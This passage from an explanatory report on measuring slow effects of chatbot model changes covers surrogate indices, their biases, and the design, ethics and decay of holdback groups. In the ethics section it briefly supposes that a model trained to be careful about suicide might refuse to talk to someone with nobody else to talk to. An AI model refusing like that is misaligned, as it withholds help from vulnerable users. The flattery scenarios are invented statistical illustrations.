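A company can also combine several short-term measurements. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a method that uses two sets of data. One is the new experiment, which has only short-term measurements so far. The other is a set of records on other people, with both their short-term measurements and their long-term outcomes. The method has three steps:

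1. In the records, fit the long-term outcome to the short-term measurements and to background characteristics such as age.
2. Use the fit to predict the long-term outcome of each person in the new experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

If the fit is linear, the result is a weighted sum of the short-term effects, where the weights b₁, b₂ and so on come from the records:

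estimated long-term effect = b₁ × (effect on measurement 1) + b₂ × (effect on measurement 2) + …

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in California. A randomised trial in Riverside followed 5,445 people for nine years, over which the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers fitted the index to data on 13,725 people in three other places, then applied it to only the first 18 months of employment, earnings and welfare records from Riverside. They estimated a nine-year effect of 6.1 points. The average effect over the first 18 months was 11.7 points, so anyone who assumed it would last would have overestimated the nine-year effect by more than 80%.

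The index did much worse with just three months of data, estimating an effect of only 1.1 points. One week is a smaller share of a year than three months is of nine years, so estimating a chatbot's one-year effect from a one-week test may be harder than the Riverside estimate was.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports another success. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the effect on actual 18-month revenue. Both results concern jobs and money, which organisations routinely record from the start. Few companies have the years of records on their users' wellbeing needed to fit such an index.

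### A surrogate with the wrong sign

Random assignment makes the short-term comparison fair. To get from there to the long-term effect, the surrogate index needs three more things to be true:

- No hidden causes affect both the short-term measurements and the long-term outcome.
- The whole effect of the change passes through the short-term measurements.
- The relation between the short-term measurements and the long-term outcome is the same in the new experiment as in the records.

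Suppose a company's records show that users who are one point more satisfied in a given week, on a 100-point scale, score 0.5 points higher on wellbeing six months later (again, the figures are invented). The company tests a more flattering model for a week, and satisfaction rises by 2 points. The index predicts that wellbeing will rise by 0.5 × 2 = 1 point.

Satisfaction causes only 0.2 of the 0.5 points. The rest appears because people with easier lives tend to give higher ratings now and to feel better later. The 2 extra points of satisfaction therefore add only 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points of wellbeing. Months of flattery also make people less patient with friends who disagree with them, which lowers their wellbeing by 1.5 points. The true effect is 0.4 − 1.5 = −1.1 points.

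Adding users would make the company more confident in the wrong answer. With 50,000 users per group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the predicted effect runs from 0.88 to 1.12, if the company treats the fit as exact. An interval from wellbeing scores after six months would be twice as wide, but it would be centred on the right answer. Sigerson and colleagues report that, in practice, surrogate indices often give much narrower intervals than the long-term outcome would, and that those intervals leave out any bias from hidden causes.

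More short-term measurements can help. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement, which gets clicks from people who have no interest in buying. Clicks alone would make the advertisement look successful, but adding the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error. The chatbot company could likewise ask users how they get on with people who disagree with them. The index can then account for a loss of patience with those people that starts in the first week, but no first-week measurement will show a loss that takes three months to start.

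### Why a lasting change of model is a hard case

Hidden common causes are hard to avoid in usage data. Someone with a lot of free time will use a chatbot heavily both this week and next year, whatever the model is like. Ignoring such causes makes surrogates overestimate long-term effects, according to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024). That paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) present corrections, which need assumptions of their own.

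Ordinary statistical controls can fail badly, as they did with Pandora's data. In the experiment, one more advertisement per hour reduced listening by 2.1%. Goli and colleagues also estimated this effect from the 18 million listeners in the control group, whose advertising varied for reasons other than the experiment. A simple regression gave 3.5%. Controlling for age, zip code and earlier behaviour gave 6.3%, and a more sophisticated method gave 11.5%. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often a person hears the same advertisement. People who listen all day use up the supply, so heavy listening is a cause of fewer advertisements per hour as well as a result.

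The observational data suggested that more advertisements would reduce paid subscriptions, but in the experiment they increased subscriptions because some listeners paid to avoid them. These estimates related listening and subscriptions directly to advertising, so none was a surrogate index. But an index that a company fits to usage records can have the same kind of error.

A lasting change of model also breaks the assumption that the whole effect passes through the short-term measurements. Two people might have identical ratings, usage and survey answers at the end of a one-week test, but then one goes back to the old model while the other keeps the flattering one for six months. The index gives both the same forecast despite this difference. Sigerson and colleagues point out that any permanent change to a service has this problem. One possible solution is to assume that a person's state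 at the end of each week depends only on their state at the start and the model they use that week. The company could then measure one week's change and apply it repeatedly, provided it had measured everything about the person's state that matters.

An estimate of a long-term effect can also mislead if it leaves out people who stop using the product. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) simulates a streaming service that adds advertisements between streams. Among people still using the service, the estimated effect on clicks was +0.32 in the first week and close to zero in the long run. But the advertisements drove people away, so the effect on the total clicks a user would ever make was −0.70. The researchers designed the simulation to produce this pattern, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is, but it illustrates why a company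 should track everyone it assigned to a model, including those who stop using it.

The relation in the records may also not hold for a new model. High ratings for a blunt model usually mean that its answers were good, but if the new model flatters people, they may rate it highly only because they enjoy the flattery. One workshop participant described a similar problem with notifications. Even if people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a team can raise day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days without making anyone more likely to stay.

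Some differences between the records and the experiment don't bias the estimated effect. Given the same early history, people in Riverside ended up with employment about one percentage point lower than people in the other three places. The index may still have come close because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when the treatment and control groups are compared. A flattering model changes what a rating means in the treatment group only, so the error stays in the comparison.

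Without the assumptions, the short-term data are very weak evidence of the long-term effect. When Athey and colleagues dropped the assumption that the 18 months of measurements captured everything relevant about the programme, they calculated that its effect on employment could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points, so the data alone could not establish whether the programme helped.

Many workshop participants doubted that the assumptions held on their platforms, but two organisations reported that their observational indices usually led to the same launch decisions as the long-term results. A biased index can still be useful for routine decisions, but that gives little reassurance about harms the index doesn't measure.

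### Learning a surrogate from past experiments

The workshop participants preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments where possible. A company can plot each experiment's short-term effect against its long-term effect and fit a line. Random assignment keeps hidden causes from biasing the effects estimated within each experiment, but chance can still produce a misleading line.

By luck, one experiment's treatment group will contain slightly more enthusiastic users than its control group. They click more in the first week and are also more active three months later, so both estimated effects are too high. In another experiment the luck runs the other way, and both are too low. Across many experiments the two effects will appear to rise and fall together, even if none of the changes did anything. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across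 Many Weak Experiments*, express this as a sum. (Covariance measures how far two quantities move together.)

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of the noise

The noise can reverse the apparent relation. Suppose that clicks and later use each have a standard deviation of 1 across users and a correlation of 0.5. With 50,000 users per group, noise adds 2/50,000, or 40 millionths, to the variance of each estimated effect, and 20 millionths to their covariance. Now suppose the changes are mostly clickbait. The true effects on clicks have a variance of 25 millionths, and their covariance with the true effects on later use is −10 millionths. The slope of the line is the covariance divided by the variance of the effects on clicks:

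- true slope: −10 / 25 = −0.40
- estimated slope: (−10 + 20) / (25 + 40) = +0.15

The company would conclude that more clicks lead to more use later, when the opposite is true. Running thousands more experiments of the same size would only bring the estimate closer to +0.15. But larger experiments would help, and with a million users per group, the estimated slope would be −0.33.

Bibaut and colleagues found this bias in 96 comparisons at Netflix. When they cut each experiment to one million users, the slope was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. Subtracting an estimate of the noise reduced the bias in the covariance by about 63%.

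A company can check for the problem by randomly reshuffling which users count as treated, then fitting the line again. The shuffled experiments have no true effects, so any relation between the two measurements comes from noise. The company can also split each experiment's users in half and measure the short-term effect in one half and the long-term effect in the other, so that the two errors are independent. With this split, the slope in the clickbait example would be about −0.10, which has the right sign but is too shallow because noise still inflates the variance of the measured effects on clicks.

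Removing the shared noise can make the ranking of surrogates less accurate. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied how to rank 69 candidate surrogates using 262 past experiments at the retailer Zalando. Candidates that were more closely related to the long-term outcome across customers also tended to be better surrogates, so the shared noise contained useful information. In simulations based on these experiments, the uncorrected method put two candidates in the right order 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction and 85% for a milder one that left the shared noise in.

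Part of the reason is that the long-term effects at Zalando were so noisy that only about a tenth of their measured variation reflected real differences between experiments. The finding also depends on the same pattern holding across users and across changes. Provenzano acknowledges that where the two patterns are opposite, as with clickbait, removing the noise is right for ranking too. Flattery may well be such a case, since satisfied users could be better off on average even if a model that raises satisfaction through flattery makes users worse off.

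### Which long experiments can validate a surrogate?

To validate a surrogate, a company has to run some long experiments, either on single changes or with holdback groups. Even a few can reveal a bad surrogate, but learning a surrogate index from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as the index has components, and usually far more.

A surrogate should come from experiments on the same kind of change as the one being tested. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a surrogate from tests of notifications could be very misleading for tests of ranking. By the same reasoning, a company that wants to predict the long-term effects of replacing a chatbot's model needs long experiments on earlier replacements. It can't use Pandora's factor of three to estimate the long-term effect of flattery.

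The past tests used to check a surrogate should also include changes that turned out badly. Companies tend to stop such tests early, so most of the evidence is about how well a surrogate predicts benefits, and the company has to assume that it predicts harm equally well. A company should not keep people on a harmful model for months to fill this gap, but if it withdraws a model after an A/B test, it can still follow up both of the random groups.

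The company should record the surrogate's forecast before it sees each long-term result. It will need a fair number of results before it can trust the forecasts. If a surrogate correctly predicts the sign of the long-term effect in ten experiments out of ten, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is still 26%.

A surrogate that predicts engagement perfectly can still miss rare harms such as emotional dependence, which raises engagement. If a new model made 1 user in 10,000 so dependent on it that their use tripled, average use would rise by 0.02%. A surrogate could predict that rise correctly without revealing the harm.

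To validate a surrogate for the harm itself, the company would have to count cases of the harm in its long experiments. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 10,000 takes 235,000 users per group, and the company would need several experiments of that size, each lasting months, which few companies are likely to run. It is more practical to count something closer to the harm than engagement is, such as responses that encourage a user to withdraw from friends. The company can decide that a model which produces more of these responses shouldn't be released, even if it doesn't know how many of them lead to lasting damage.

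## How to set up a holdback group

A holdback group, also called a holdout, is a small random group of users who stay on the old model when a company releases a new one to everyone else. To measure directly how the new model affects people over six months, the company has to keep the holdback group on the old model for six months and compare it with users who have the new one.

People in a holdback group don't have to do anything, so the group is easier to sustain than a research trial. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), which compares ways of studying how people use AI over time, warns that long participation schedules cause people to drop out. The randomised chatbot trials it describes lasted three or four weeks.

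### Deciding whether a holdback is worth running

Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe how LinkedIn ran more than 5,000 experiments a year. Its long-term holdbacks typically kept about 5% of users off a new feature for over a month, and most of them ended "without any learning". They recommend a holdback only if the company has a clear question and a strong belief that people will use the feature differently over time. They give three examples:

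- The effect takes a long time to settle as people get used to the change.
- People need time to discover the feature, so an early result of zero may be misleading.
- The short test showed a large effect on an important business metric, and the company needs to know whether it will last before putting it in a financial forecast.

A new chatbot model meets the general test for a holdback group if the company suspects that some users will slowly come to depend on it. The question should still be narrow enough to determine the rest of the design. For example, the company could ask, "Does the new model raise the share of users who say they have stopped seeing friends, within six months?" It can work out from that question what to count and how many users to hold back, which it couldn't do from a broad question like "Is the new model good for people?"

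### One change or all of them?

A company can hold back a group of users from a single change or from everything it releases over some period. The latter is called a cumulative holdback and is common. Statsig, which sells experimentation software, says in its guide *Don't be a Holdout holdout* (2022) that most product teams on Facebook's core app hold back 1–5% of users for six months, measure the combined effect of what they shipped, then end the holdback and select a new group.

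Adding up the results of the separate A/B tests would take less work than running a holdback group, but the total would be biased. A company tends to release a change when luck has made its results look good, so the total would overstate benefits and understate harms. In the test with 50,000 users per group, suppose each new model really raises the share of users giving a thumbs-down from 2.0% to 2.1%. About 80% of these models would show no significant rise. If the company released only those, their measured rises would average 0.07 percentage points instead of 0.1.

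A cumulative holdback also makes gradual deterioration easier to detect. If ten releases each raise a failure rate by 10%, users held back from all ten are still on the original model, so the company can compare its failure rate with one about 2.6 times as high.

The disadvantage is that the company won't know which release caused an effect. Sigerson and colleagues list isolating the long-term effect of each refinement as an open problem. If the company is worried about one model in particular, it should hold a group back from that model alone.

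A cumulative holdback needs a suitable comparison group. Most users will have taken part in A/B tests during the period, including tests of versions that the company rejected. Goetz-Weiss and Cai, in *Two ways to measure the cumulative impact of experiments*, a guide from the software company Datadog, describe a design with three random groups:

- The holdback group (1–5% of users) keeps the product as it was at the start and takes part in no A/B tests.
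- A second group, also 1–5%, takes part in no tests either, but gets each change once the company has accepted it.
- Everyone else (90–98%) takes part in the A/B tests.

The difference between the two small groups is the effect of the accepted changes. If the company compared the holdback with everyone else, the difference would also include any lasting effects of the rejected versions. For example, some users might have become too trusting during a week with a flattering model that the company never released. GrowthBook, another software vendor, includes the effects of rejected versions because they are part of what happened to users. That is the better choice for measuring how the company's whole programme of testing and releasing affects people.

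Spotify's *Cumulative holdback evaluations* describes a different procedure. At the end of the quarter, the company splits the holdback group in two, gives one half all the changes at once, and runs an ordinary A/B test for three to four weeks. This works for effects that appear quickly, but it is a poor design for detecting slow harm because nobody in the test has had the new version for more than a month.

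### Whom to hold back, and how many

The company should usually assign users to the holdback group by account. If it assigned each conversation separately, the same person would use both models, and any change in their habits would affect both sides of the comparison. A common method is to run each account's ID through a hash function, which turns it into an effectively random number, and hold back the accounts whose numbers fall in a certain range. The assignment then stays the same for as long as the account exists, and the company can assign new accounts in the same way.

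When a feature only works if colleagues share it, Statsig recommends holding back whole organisations. This reduces precision because people in one workplace tend to resemble each other. With 50 users per organisation and a correlation of 0.02 between colleagues, the design effect is 1.98, so the test needs about twice as many users for the same precision.

The usual 1–5% says little about what a holdback can detect, which depends mainly on the number of failures in the group. Suppose the chatbot with 100 million users holds back 1% of them, or a million people, and a failure affects 1 in 10,000 users a month under the old model. The company should expect 100 failures a month in the holdback group. The standard deviation of that count is √100 = 10, or 10% of the expected number. The comparison group is so large that it adds almost no chance variation. For 80% power, the true difference must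 be 2.80 standard errors, so the minimum detectable effect is about 28% of the base rate. In general:

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.80 / √(failures expected in the holdback group)

With the three-group design, the company would compare two groups of a million, and the minimum detectable effect would rise to about 44%.

The table shows the smallest rise that a million-person holdback can detect when the comparison group is far larger. Where the company expects 12 failures or fewer, the figures come from an exact calculation. The 12-month figures are based on the assumptions that each failure affects a different person and that the rise is present throughout.

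| Base rate per month | Failures expected in 1 month | Detectable rise | Failures expected in 12 months | Detectable rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9% | 12,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 28% | 1,200 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 120% | 120 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 620% | 12 | 105% |

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the company expects one failure a month in the holdback group. Even if the group had no failures, the difference would be statistically significant only if the rate among everyone else were at least 3.7 in a million. To detect a doubling of the failure rate within a month, the company would have to hold back about 13 million people.

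A holdback therefore lengthens the experiment window but does little to help detect rare failures. It is much more useful for detecting a harm that grows with exposure. Take the earlier example of a problem that affects 1 user in 100,000 in the first week, 2 in the second and so on, and suppose it never happens under the old model. In the first week, a million people on the new model would have 10 cases. After 26 weeks they would have had about 3,500, while a million people in the holdback group would have had none. The company would easily detect that difference if it was counting cases of this problem.

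### How long, what to measure and when to stop

The length of the holdback should depend on how quickly the company expects the effect to build up. If the gap between the current effect and its final size halves every six months, the effect takes about 20 months to reach 90% of its final size.

In a cumulative holdback, users have had less time to react to the later changes. Suppose a company releases changes evenly over six months, and the gap between each change's current effect and its final effect halves every month. At the end of the six months, the changes will have reached an average of only 76% of their final effect. Waiting three more months without new changes would raise the average to 97%. GrowthBook reports that product teams at X, formerly Twitter, added features for half a year and then spent the next quarter measuring their effects.

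The company should choose outcomes that fit the question it is asking, and choose them before it sees any results. Cunningham and colleagues found that companies often use holdbacks to set goals for product teams, with metrics such as daily users, the number of posts people see, and content quality. An AI company looking for harm that develops slowly would want to grade a random sample of conversations from both groups throughout the test, and ask both groups the same survey questions. It should check that the grader is equally accurate on both models, since the grader will have had much more practice with the old one.

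Some people may need an exemption from the experiment, such as children or customers whose contracts promise the latest model. The company should leave them out of both groups, and should decide whom to exempt using only what it knew before assignment. If it removed people from the holdback after a crisis, the group would look healthier than it was. Someone who must move to the new model for their own safety should move, but the company should keep counting them in their original group. Exemptions can also defeat the purpose of the holdback. If 2% of users account for nearly all the failures, exempting those users leaves almost no failures to count.

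Spotify says companies generally don't need to withhold minor bug fixes from the holdback group, but it warns against exempting other changes just because their impact seems small. Many small effects can add up, and a cumulative holdback is meant to measure their total.

The company should also set an end date and a rule for stopping early if one group is clearly doing worse. Drawing a new random group for each period keeps the same people from missing every improvement. Spotify creates the next group before the current one ends, so a test that spans both periods can leave out both groups. When the holdback ends, the company can give everyone the same model and keep measuring for a few weeks. Any difference that remains comes from what people learned earlier, as in Google's advertising experiments.

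### Three holdbacks that lasted for years

Twitter began ranking posts with a personalised algorithm in 2016, but kept a random 1% of accounts on the old timeline, which showed the newest posts first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this holdback group with a random 4% of accounts that had the new timeline. Twitter assigned each new account to a group when it was created, and the account stayed in that group permanently. By 2020 the holdback group contained nearly two million daily active accounts.

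The researchers measured how much further politicians' posts reached on the personalised timeline, adjusting for group size. An amplification of 100% means that a user with the personalised timeline was twice as likely to see a party's posts as a user without it. In six of the seven countries studied, the largest mainstream party on the right was amplified more than its counterpart on the left. In Canada, for example, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. The researchers found no significant link between individual politicians' amplification and their party.

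This question had little to do with whether people liked the new timeline, and the holdback made it possible to answer it four years after the experiment began. That is a reason not to apply LinkedIn's advice too strictly, because a company can't foresee every question it will want to ask about a model. But keeping a group indefinitely in case it becomes useful can harm the people in it. Cunningham and colleagues cite another analysis of the same holdback, which found that posts its members saw were about 8% more likely to be "marginally abusive".

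The groups also affected each other. People on the old timeline saw posts that people on the new one had shared, so Huszár and colleagues think their study probably underestimated the effects of personalisation. Twitter also kept changing the algorithm, partly in response to differences between the groups. The comparison therefore measures the personalised timeline as it was in 2020, after four years of revisions.

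Facebook has shown no newsfeed ads to a random 0.5% of its users since 2013. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 experiment that offered users with and without ads between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. The company paid a small random sample of those who accepted, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The median user without ads wanted $31.95, and the median user with ads wanted $31.04.

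This difference is not significant. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of advertisements on Facebook's monthly value runs from a $3.06 decrease to a $1.25 increase, and the minimum detectable effect was $3.18, or about 10% of the value. The survey limited the precision, even though the holdback was very large and had run for nine years. Facebook invited 9.6 million people to take the survey and got 53,083 usable answers. People without advertisements were more likely to respond (3.1% against 2.4% of those who saw the invitation), though the researchers weighted the answers to correct for such differences.

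Time on Facebook, which the company logs automatically, differed much more clearly between the groups, with people who saw advertisements spending 9.4% less time there. A company that looked only at time would conclude that advertisements made the product worse, although the survey showed no significant loss. Someone designing a holdback for a chatbot should expect similarly conflicting results and decide in advance which measure will count for more.

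Facebook's "minimum integrity holdout" is the closest of the three to a safety experiment. The company gave a random group a version of the newsfeed with fewer of the ranking terms that push down low-quality posts. The most important terms it omitted were those for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. Cunningham and colleagues report that after one month people in this group were more active on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

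*The Unbearably High Cost of Cutting Trust & Safety Corners* (Motyl and Ellingson, 2024), written by two specialists in online safety, gives a similar account of a series of Meta experiments that withheld protections from some users for at least two years. Many of the unprotected users became less active or left, while those with the strongest protections became more active over time. Neither account gives the size of the later effects. Even so, a one-month test would have favoured removing the protections, and only a long holdback could show that this was a mistake even by the company's own commercial measures.

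### What is different about AI models

No AI developer appears to have published a description of a holdback group for a model. The nearest example is a before-and-after comparison. Anthropic ran an analysis for the nonprofit evaluator METR on about 250,000 conversations with its coding tool, from a period in April and May 2026 that included the release of a new model. METR could compare how people used the tool before and after the release, but anything else that changed in those weeks would also affect the comparison.

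Developers may run holdbacks without saying so. One reason they may find holdbacks harder than Facebook did is the cost of keeping the old model running. Withholding advertisements takes little more than a branch in the code, while an old language model needs its own computing capacity. Anthropic says in its deprecation commitments that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in line with the number of models. OpenAI retired o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in May 2026 as part of removing older models with limited usage, and a model kept for a 1% holdback would also have limited usage. A company that released a model every month and ran a separate six-month holdback for each would have to serve about six old models at once, while a cumulative holdback would need only one.

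A developer must also decide what to do when it finds a safety problem during the holdback. It can keep the group on the version it started with, flaws included (a frozen holdback), or give the group safety fixes but no other changes (a patched holdback). Twitter's holdback was patched in this sense, because the company removed or labelled rule-breaking posts in the same way for both groups.

A frozen holdback measures the effect of everything the company has changed, while a patched one leaves out the effect of the fixes. For a chatbot, patching is easy if the fix is a separate filter that checks responses from any model. It is much harder if the fix came from further training, because retraining the old model would produce another new model with its own unintended differences. The company could instead send high-risk conversations in the holdback group to the new model, but then it could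 no longer compare how the two models handle them.

Patches also make effects harder to detect with the holdback. If a filter blocks 80% of failures in both groups, the expected number of failures in the million-person holdback falls from 100 a month to 20, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 28% to about 63%. It still seems right to patch serious failures by default, keep a dated record of each patch, and end the holdback if an important fix can't be separated from the new model.

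Memory also makes the two groups harder to compare. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* tells users that their previous conversations can carry over to newer models, including what they have said about their interests and goals. A new model may therefore continue habits that began with the old one, such as calling the user by a pet name. The simplest remedy is to analyse accounts opened after the release separately, since they have no history with another model. The company can do this only if it keeps assigning new accounts to both groups. However, new users may react differently from people who have used a chatbot for years.

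Finally, people in the holdback group know from the news what they are missing. When OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to GPT-5 in August 2025, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported a flood of complaints, some from people whose work relied on the older models. Fortune (2026) later described users begging OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, not to retire GPT-4o. Some people in a holdback would resent being left on the old model, and others would be relieved. Some would open a second account or go to a competitor. The company would measure these reactions together with the effects of the models' answers, and the reactions could well be larger. Holdbacks should work better for the frequent updates that don't get a new name.

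People who choose to stay on an old model don't make a good holdback group, because they are likely to differ from other users in many ways, including how attached they are to a chatbot. For example, Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3 available since retiring it in January 2026, but the people who still use it want that particular model.

### Is it wrong to withhold a protective change?

The objection to a holdback is strongest when the new version is meant to be safer. The company believes the new version would protect people, yet it withholds that version from a randomly chosen group. These people usually don't know about the experiment, so they can't refuse. Ethics boards that oversee research on people often have no role in such decisions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that no such board reviewed their study, in which only advertisements were at stake.

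Meta defends withholding enforcement from a small share of posts that break its rules. It leaves these posts in place for up to seven days to measure how much enforcement achieves, but says it never delays action on severe violations such as images of child exploitation. These limits seem sensible for measuring immediate effects, but seven days is too short to measure slow ones. The unprotected group in the minimum integrity holdout went without some protections for two years.

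The best argument for a holdback is that changes meant to protect users don't always do so. A model trained to be careful about suicide might refuse to talk to someone who has nobody else to talk to. If the company doesn't know whether a change helps, it doesn't know which group it is putting at risk. Doctors use similar uncertainty, which they call equipoise, to justify randomised trials of new treatments. The people held back are also no worse off than everybody was before the release, although this argument is weaker if the company has since learned that the old model is dangerous.

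Even a small chance that a new model makes a failure more common can justify a holdback. In an invented example, a failure affects 1 in 10,000 of the chatbot's 100 million users each month, and a new model will probably halve that rate. If it does, keeping a million people on the old model for a month causes about 50 failures that the company could have prevented. But if the new model instead raises the rate by half, it causes about 5,000 extra failures a month. If the holdback lets the company discover this a month sooner, it prevents more failures than it causes on average, provided the chance of such an increase is above about 1%.

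This calculation supports a holdback only when the company has no safer way to find out. An A/B test before the release could detect a sudden rise of this size, so after a good test the remaining doubt should mostly be about slow effects. The calculation also gives the same weight to a failure the company knowingly allowed as to one it failed to foresee, which many people would reject.

Even a justified holdback can be larger or longer than it needs to be. In the example, holding back 250,000 people would be enough to detect the halving within a month with about 80% power, and it would allow about 12 preventable failures instead of 50. If the company held back a million people for a year, it would allow about 600, almost all of them after the answer was clear.

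The company could also tell users that it runs holdbacks and let anyone opt out. It would still count people who opted out as members of their original group, as Twitter did with people who switched off the personalised timeline. This would shrink the measured effect a little, but the people who stayed would at least have had a choice.

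## How holdback groups lose their value over time

Running a holdback group for longer gives slow effects more time to appear, but it also gives the comparison more time to go wrong. "Holdback fatigue" would be a natural name for this, but no published study appears to use the phrase as an established term. It could mean several things:

- People in the group tire of the old version, and leave or find a way to use the new one.
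- The comparison decays for technical reasons, such as the company losing track of who belongs to which group.
- The company's staff tire of the upkeep.

The evidence for these problems is uneven. Facebook has measured one kind of technical problem and found it large. Practitioners often report that maintaining holdback groups is a burden, but they seldom give numbers. The idea that people tire of an old version because others have a newer one is mostly speculation.

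### Do users tire of the old version?

Harness, a software company, warns that people in the holdback group "might resent" missing a better experience. Split makes a similar guess about a January-to-May holdout in *Experiment results put together are a lot more than my actual growth*. Neither company offers data. Xu and colleagues at LinkedIn claim that a long bad experience is more likely to drive people away permanently, but they don't measure this either.

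The closest measurements come from products that companies deliberately made worse. In Bing's test of degraded search, people gradually came back less often, and Facebook users without some quality protections were less active after two years. But users don't necessarily consider an older chatbot model worse, and some begged OpenAI to keep GPT-4o. How quickly people leave a holdback probably depends on which two models the company compares, and no developer seems to have published a rate.

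If people leave because the old model is worse, that is a real effect, and the company should want to know about it. It becomes an error when the company compares only the people who remain. Suppose 10% of users are unhappy and rate the chatbot 2 out of 10, while the other 90% rate it 8. The average is 7.4. Now half the unhappy users leave the holdback group, and nobody leaves the other group. Of every 100 people in the holdback, 5 unhappy and 90 content ones remain, and their average is:

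(5 × 2 + 90 × 8) / 95 ≈ 7.7

The average has risen by 0.3 points without anyone becoming happier. If the new model is exactly as good as the old one, it will look 0.3 points worse.

The same error can hide a real improvement. If the new model raises the unhappy users' rating from 2 to 4, its average is 7.6, a true gain of 0.2 points. But the remaining holdback users average 7.7, so the new model looks slightly worse.

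When a failure is rare, the company may not notice that the users who experience it are leaving. Suppose a holdback of a million people contains 100 vulnerable users who each experience one failure a month. If half of them leave, the group shrinks by only 0.005%, but its failures fall from 100 a month to 50. The new model would appear to have twice the failure rate of the old one, even if the two were equally safe.

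Some people in the holdback may still reach the new model another way, such as through a second account or an employer's subscription. Suppose 20% of the group does this, and the company surveys everyone's wellbeing. If the new model affects these people as much as it affects everyone else, the measured difference between the groups is only 80% of the true one. The test then needs about 56% more users to detect it (1/0.8² ≈ 1.56).

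For failure counts, the required sample size increases slightly more. Suppose a fault in the assignment gives 20% of the holdback group a new model that doubles a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The holdback group's rate rises to 1.2 in 10,000, and the extra failures add noise. Detecting the difference then takes about 392,000 users per group instead of 235,000, which is 67% more.

Contamination that grows over time also shrinks the measured effect, which a company could easily mistake for a novelty effect wearing off. If another 3% of the holdback group reaches the new model each month, the measured effect will shrink by more than a third over a year, even if the true effect is constant.

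### Losing track of who is in the group

In *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) use real long-term experiments to illustrate four problems: unstable cookies, survivorship bias, selection bias and perceived trends. They warn that these problems may affect the results of a long experiment more than any true difference between the versions does.

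A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a browser to recognise a returning visitor. If a company randomises by cookie, someone who clears their cookies or switches from a laptop to a phone looks like a new visitor and may get the other version. Dmitriev (2016) notes in *A/B Testing at Scale* that backing up and restoring identifiers helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Microsoft advises its experimenters to use cookie-based identifiers only in short experiments.

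Facebook (2016) measured how much unstable identifiers distort test results. The company can recognise the same person on several devices, so it took real advertising tests and simulated the results of randomising by cookie. The simulated tests underestimated the true effect by a factor of about three and needed two to three times as many people for the same power. Facebook also found that slightly over half of users had more than one cookie in July 2015. This is strong evidence that unstable identifiers matter, although Facebook had a commercial interest in the result because it offered advertisers tests that randomise by person. The study also did not follow a holdback group over time.

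A small holdback is especially vulnerable to unstable identifiers. Suppose a company uses cookies to hold back 5% of visitors, and 10% of people clear their cookies each month. Each person who clears them is randomly assigned again, with only a 5% chance of landing in the holdback. After six months, only about 53% (0.9⁶) of the holdback will have been there throughout, and nearly all the others will have used the new version. The holdback will still contain 5% of visitors, so checking its size would not reveal the problem.

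Accounts are much more stable than cookies, so this should be a smaller problem for most chatbots. But a company that lets people use its chatbot without signing in will have the same problem with those users.

Selection bias and survivorship bias can arise even if every identifier is stable. A group that admits no new users gradually becomes less like the public, because the people who remain until the end of a long experiment are, according to Dmitriev, "very different from the average user". If both groups lose the same kinds of people, the comparison is still fair, but it applies only to loyal users. Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Cookie Churn" mean?* explains that survivorship bias occurs when a company analyses only the users who stayed, for instance by averaging over people who were active in the second half of the test. The results would then exclude the unhappy users in the earlier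 example.

Many of the trends people see in short tests are due to chance, and in long tests, changes in who belongs to each group produce more. Several long-term experiments at Bing showed small changes or none, although Dmitriev reports that when a test fails to improve a metric, teams often respond that users "just need time to adapt".

Data cleaning can also remove more people from one group than from the other. Kohavi (2016), in *Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a test on the MSN homepage that increased the number of slides in a rotating panel from 12 to 16. People with the new version appeared to click much less. But the treatment group contained 49.8% of users instead of the intended 50.0%, and the team traced this small gap to Microsoft's bot filtering. The extra slides had increased activity so much that the software classified the heaviest users as bots and removed them.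 After the team fixed this, the new version was much better than the old one.

A filter for automated traffic is a serious risk in a safety test. Someone who depends on a chatbot may send hundreds of messages a day, so the filter could remove the people the company most needs to count.

A holdback's small size can make the old version seem worse. Dmitriev points out that if one version serves 90% of traffic and the other 10%, the version with more traffic runs faster because more of its content is already in the shared cache. A chatbot holdback of 1% might get slower responses for a similar reason, and people could leave because of the delay rather than the quality of the answers.

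### When the product keeps changing

Most companies keep updating a product after they release it, so everyone outside the holdback moves through a series of new versions. Sigerson and colleagues suggest treating a person's outcome as a function of every version they have had:

outcome at time t = Y(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₜ)

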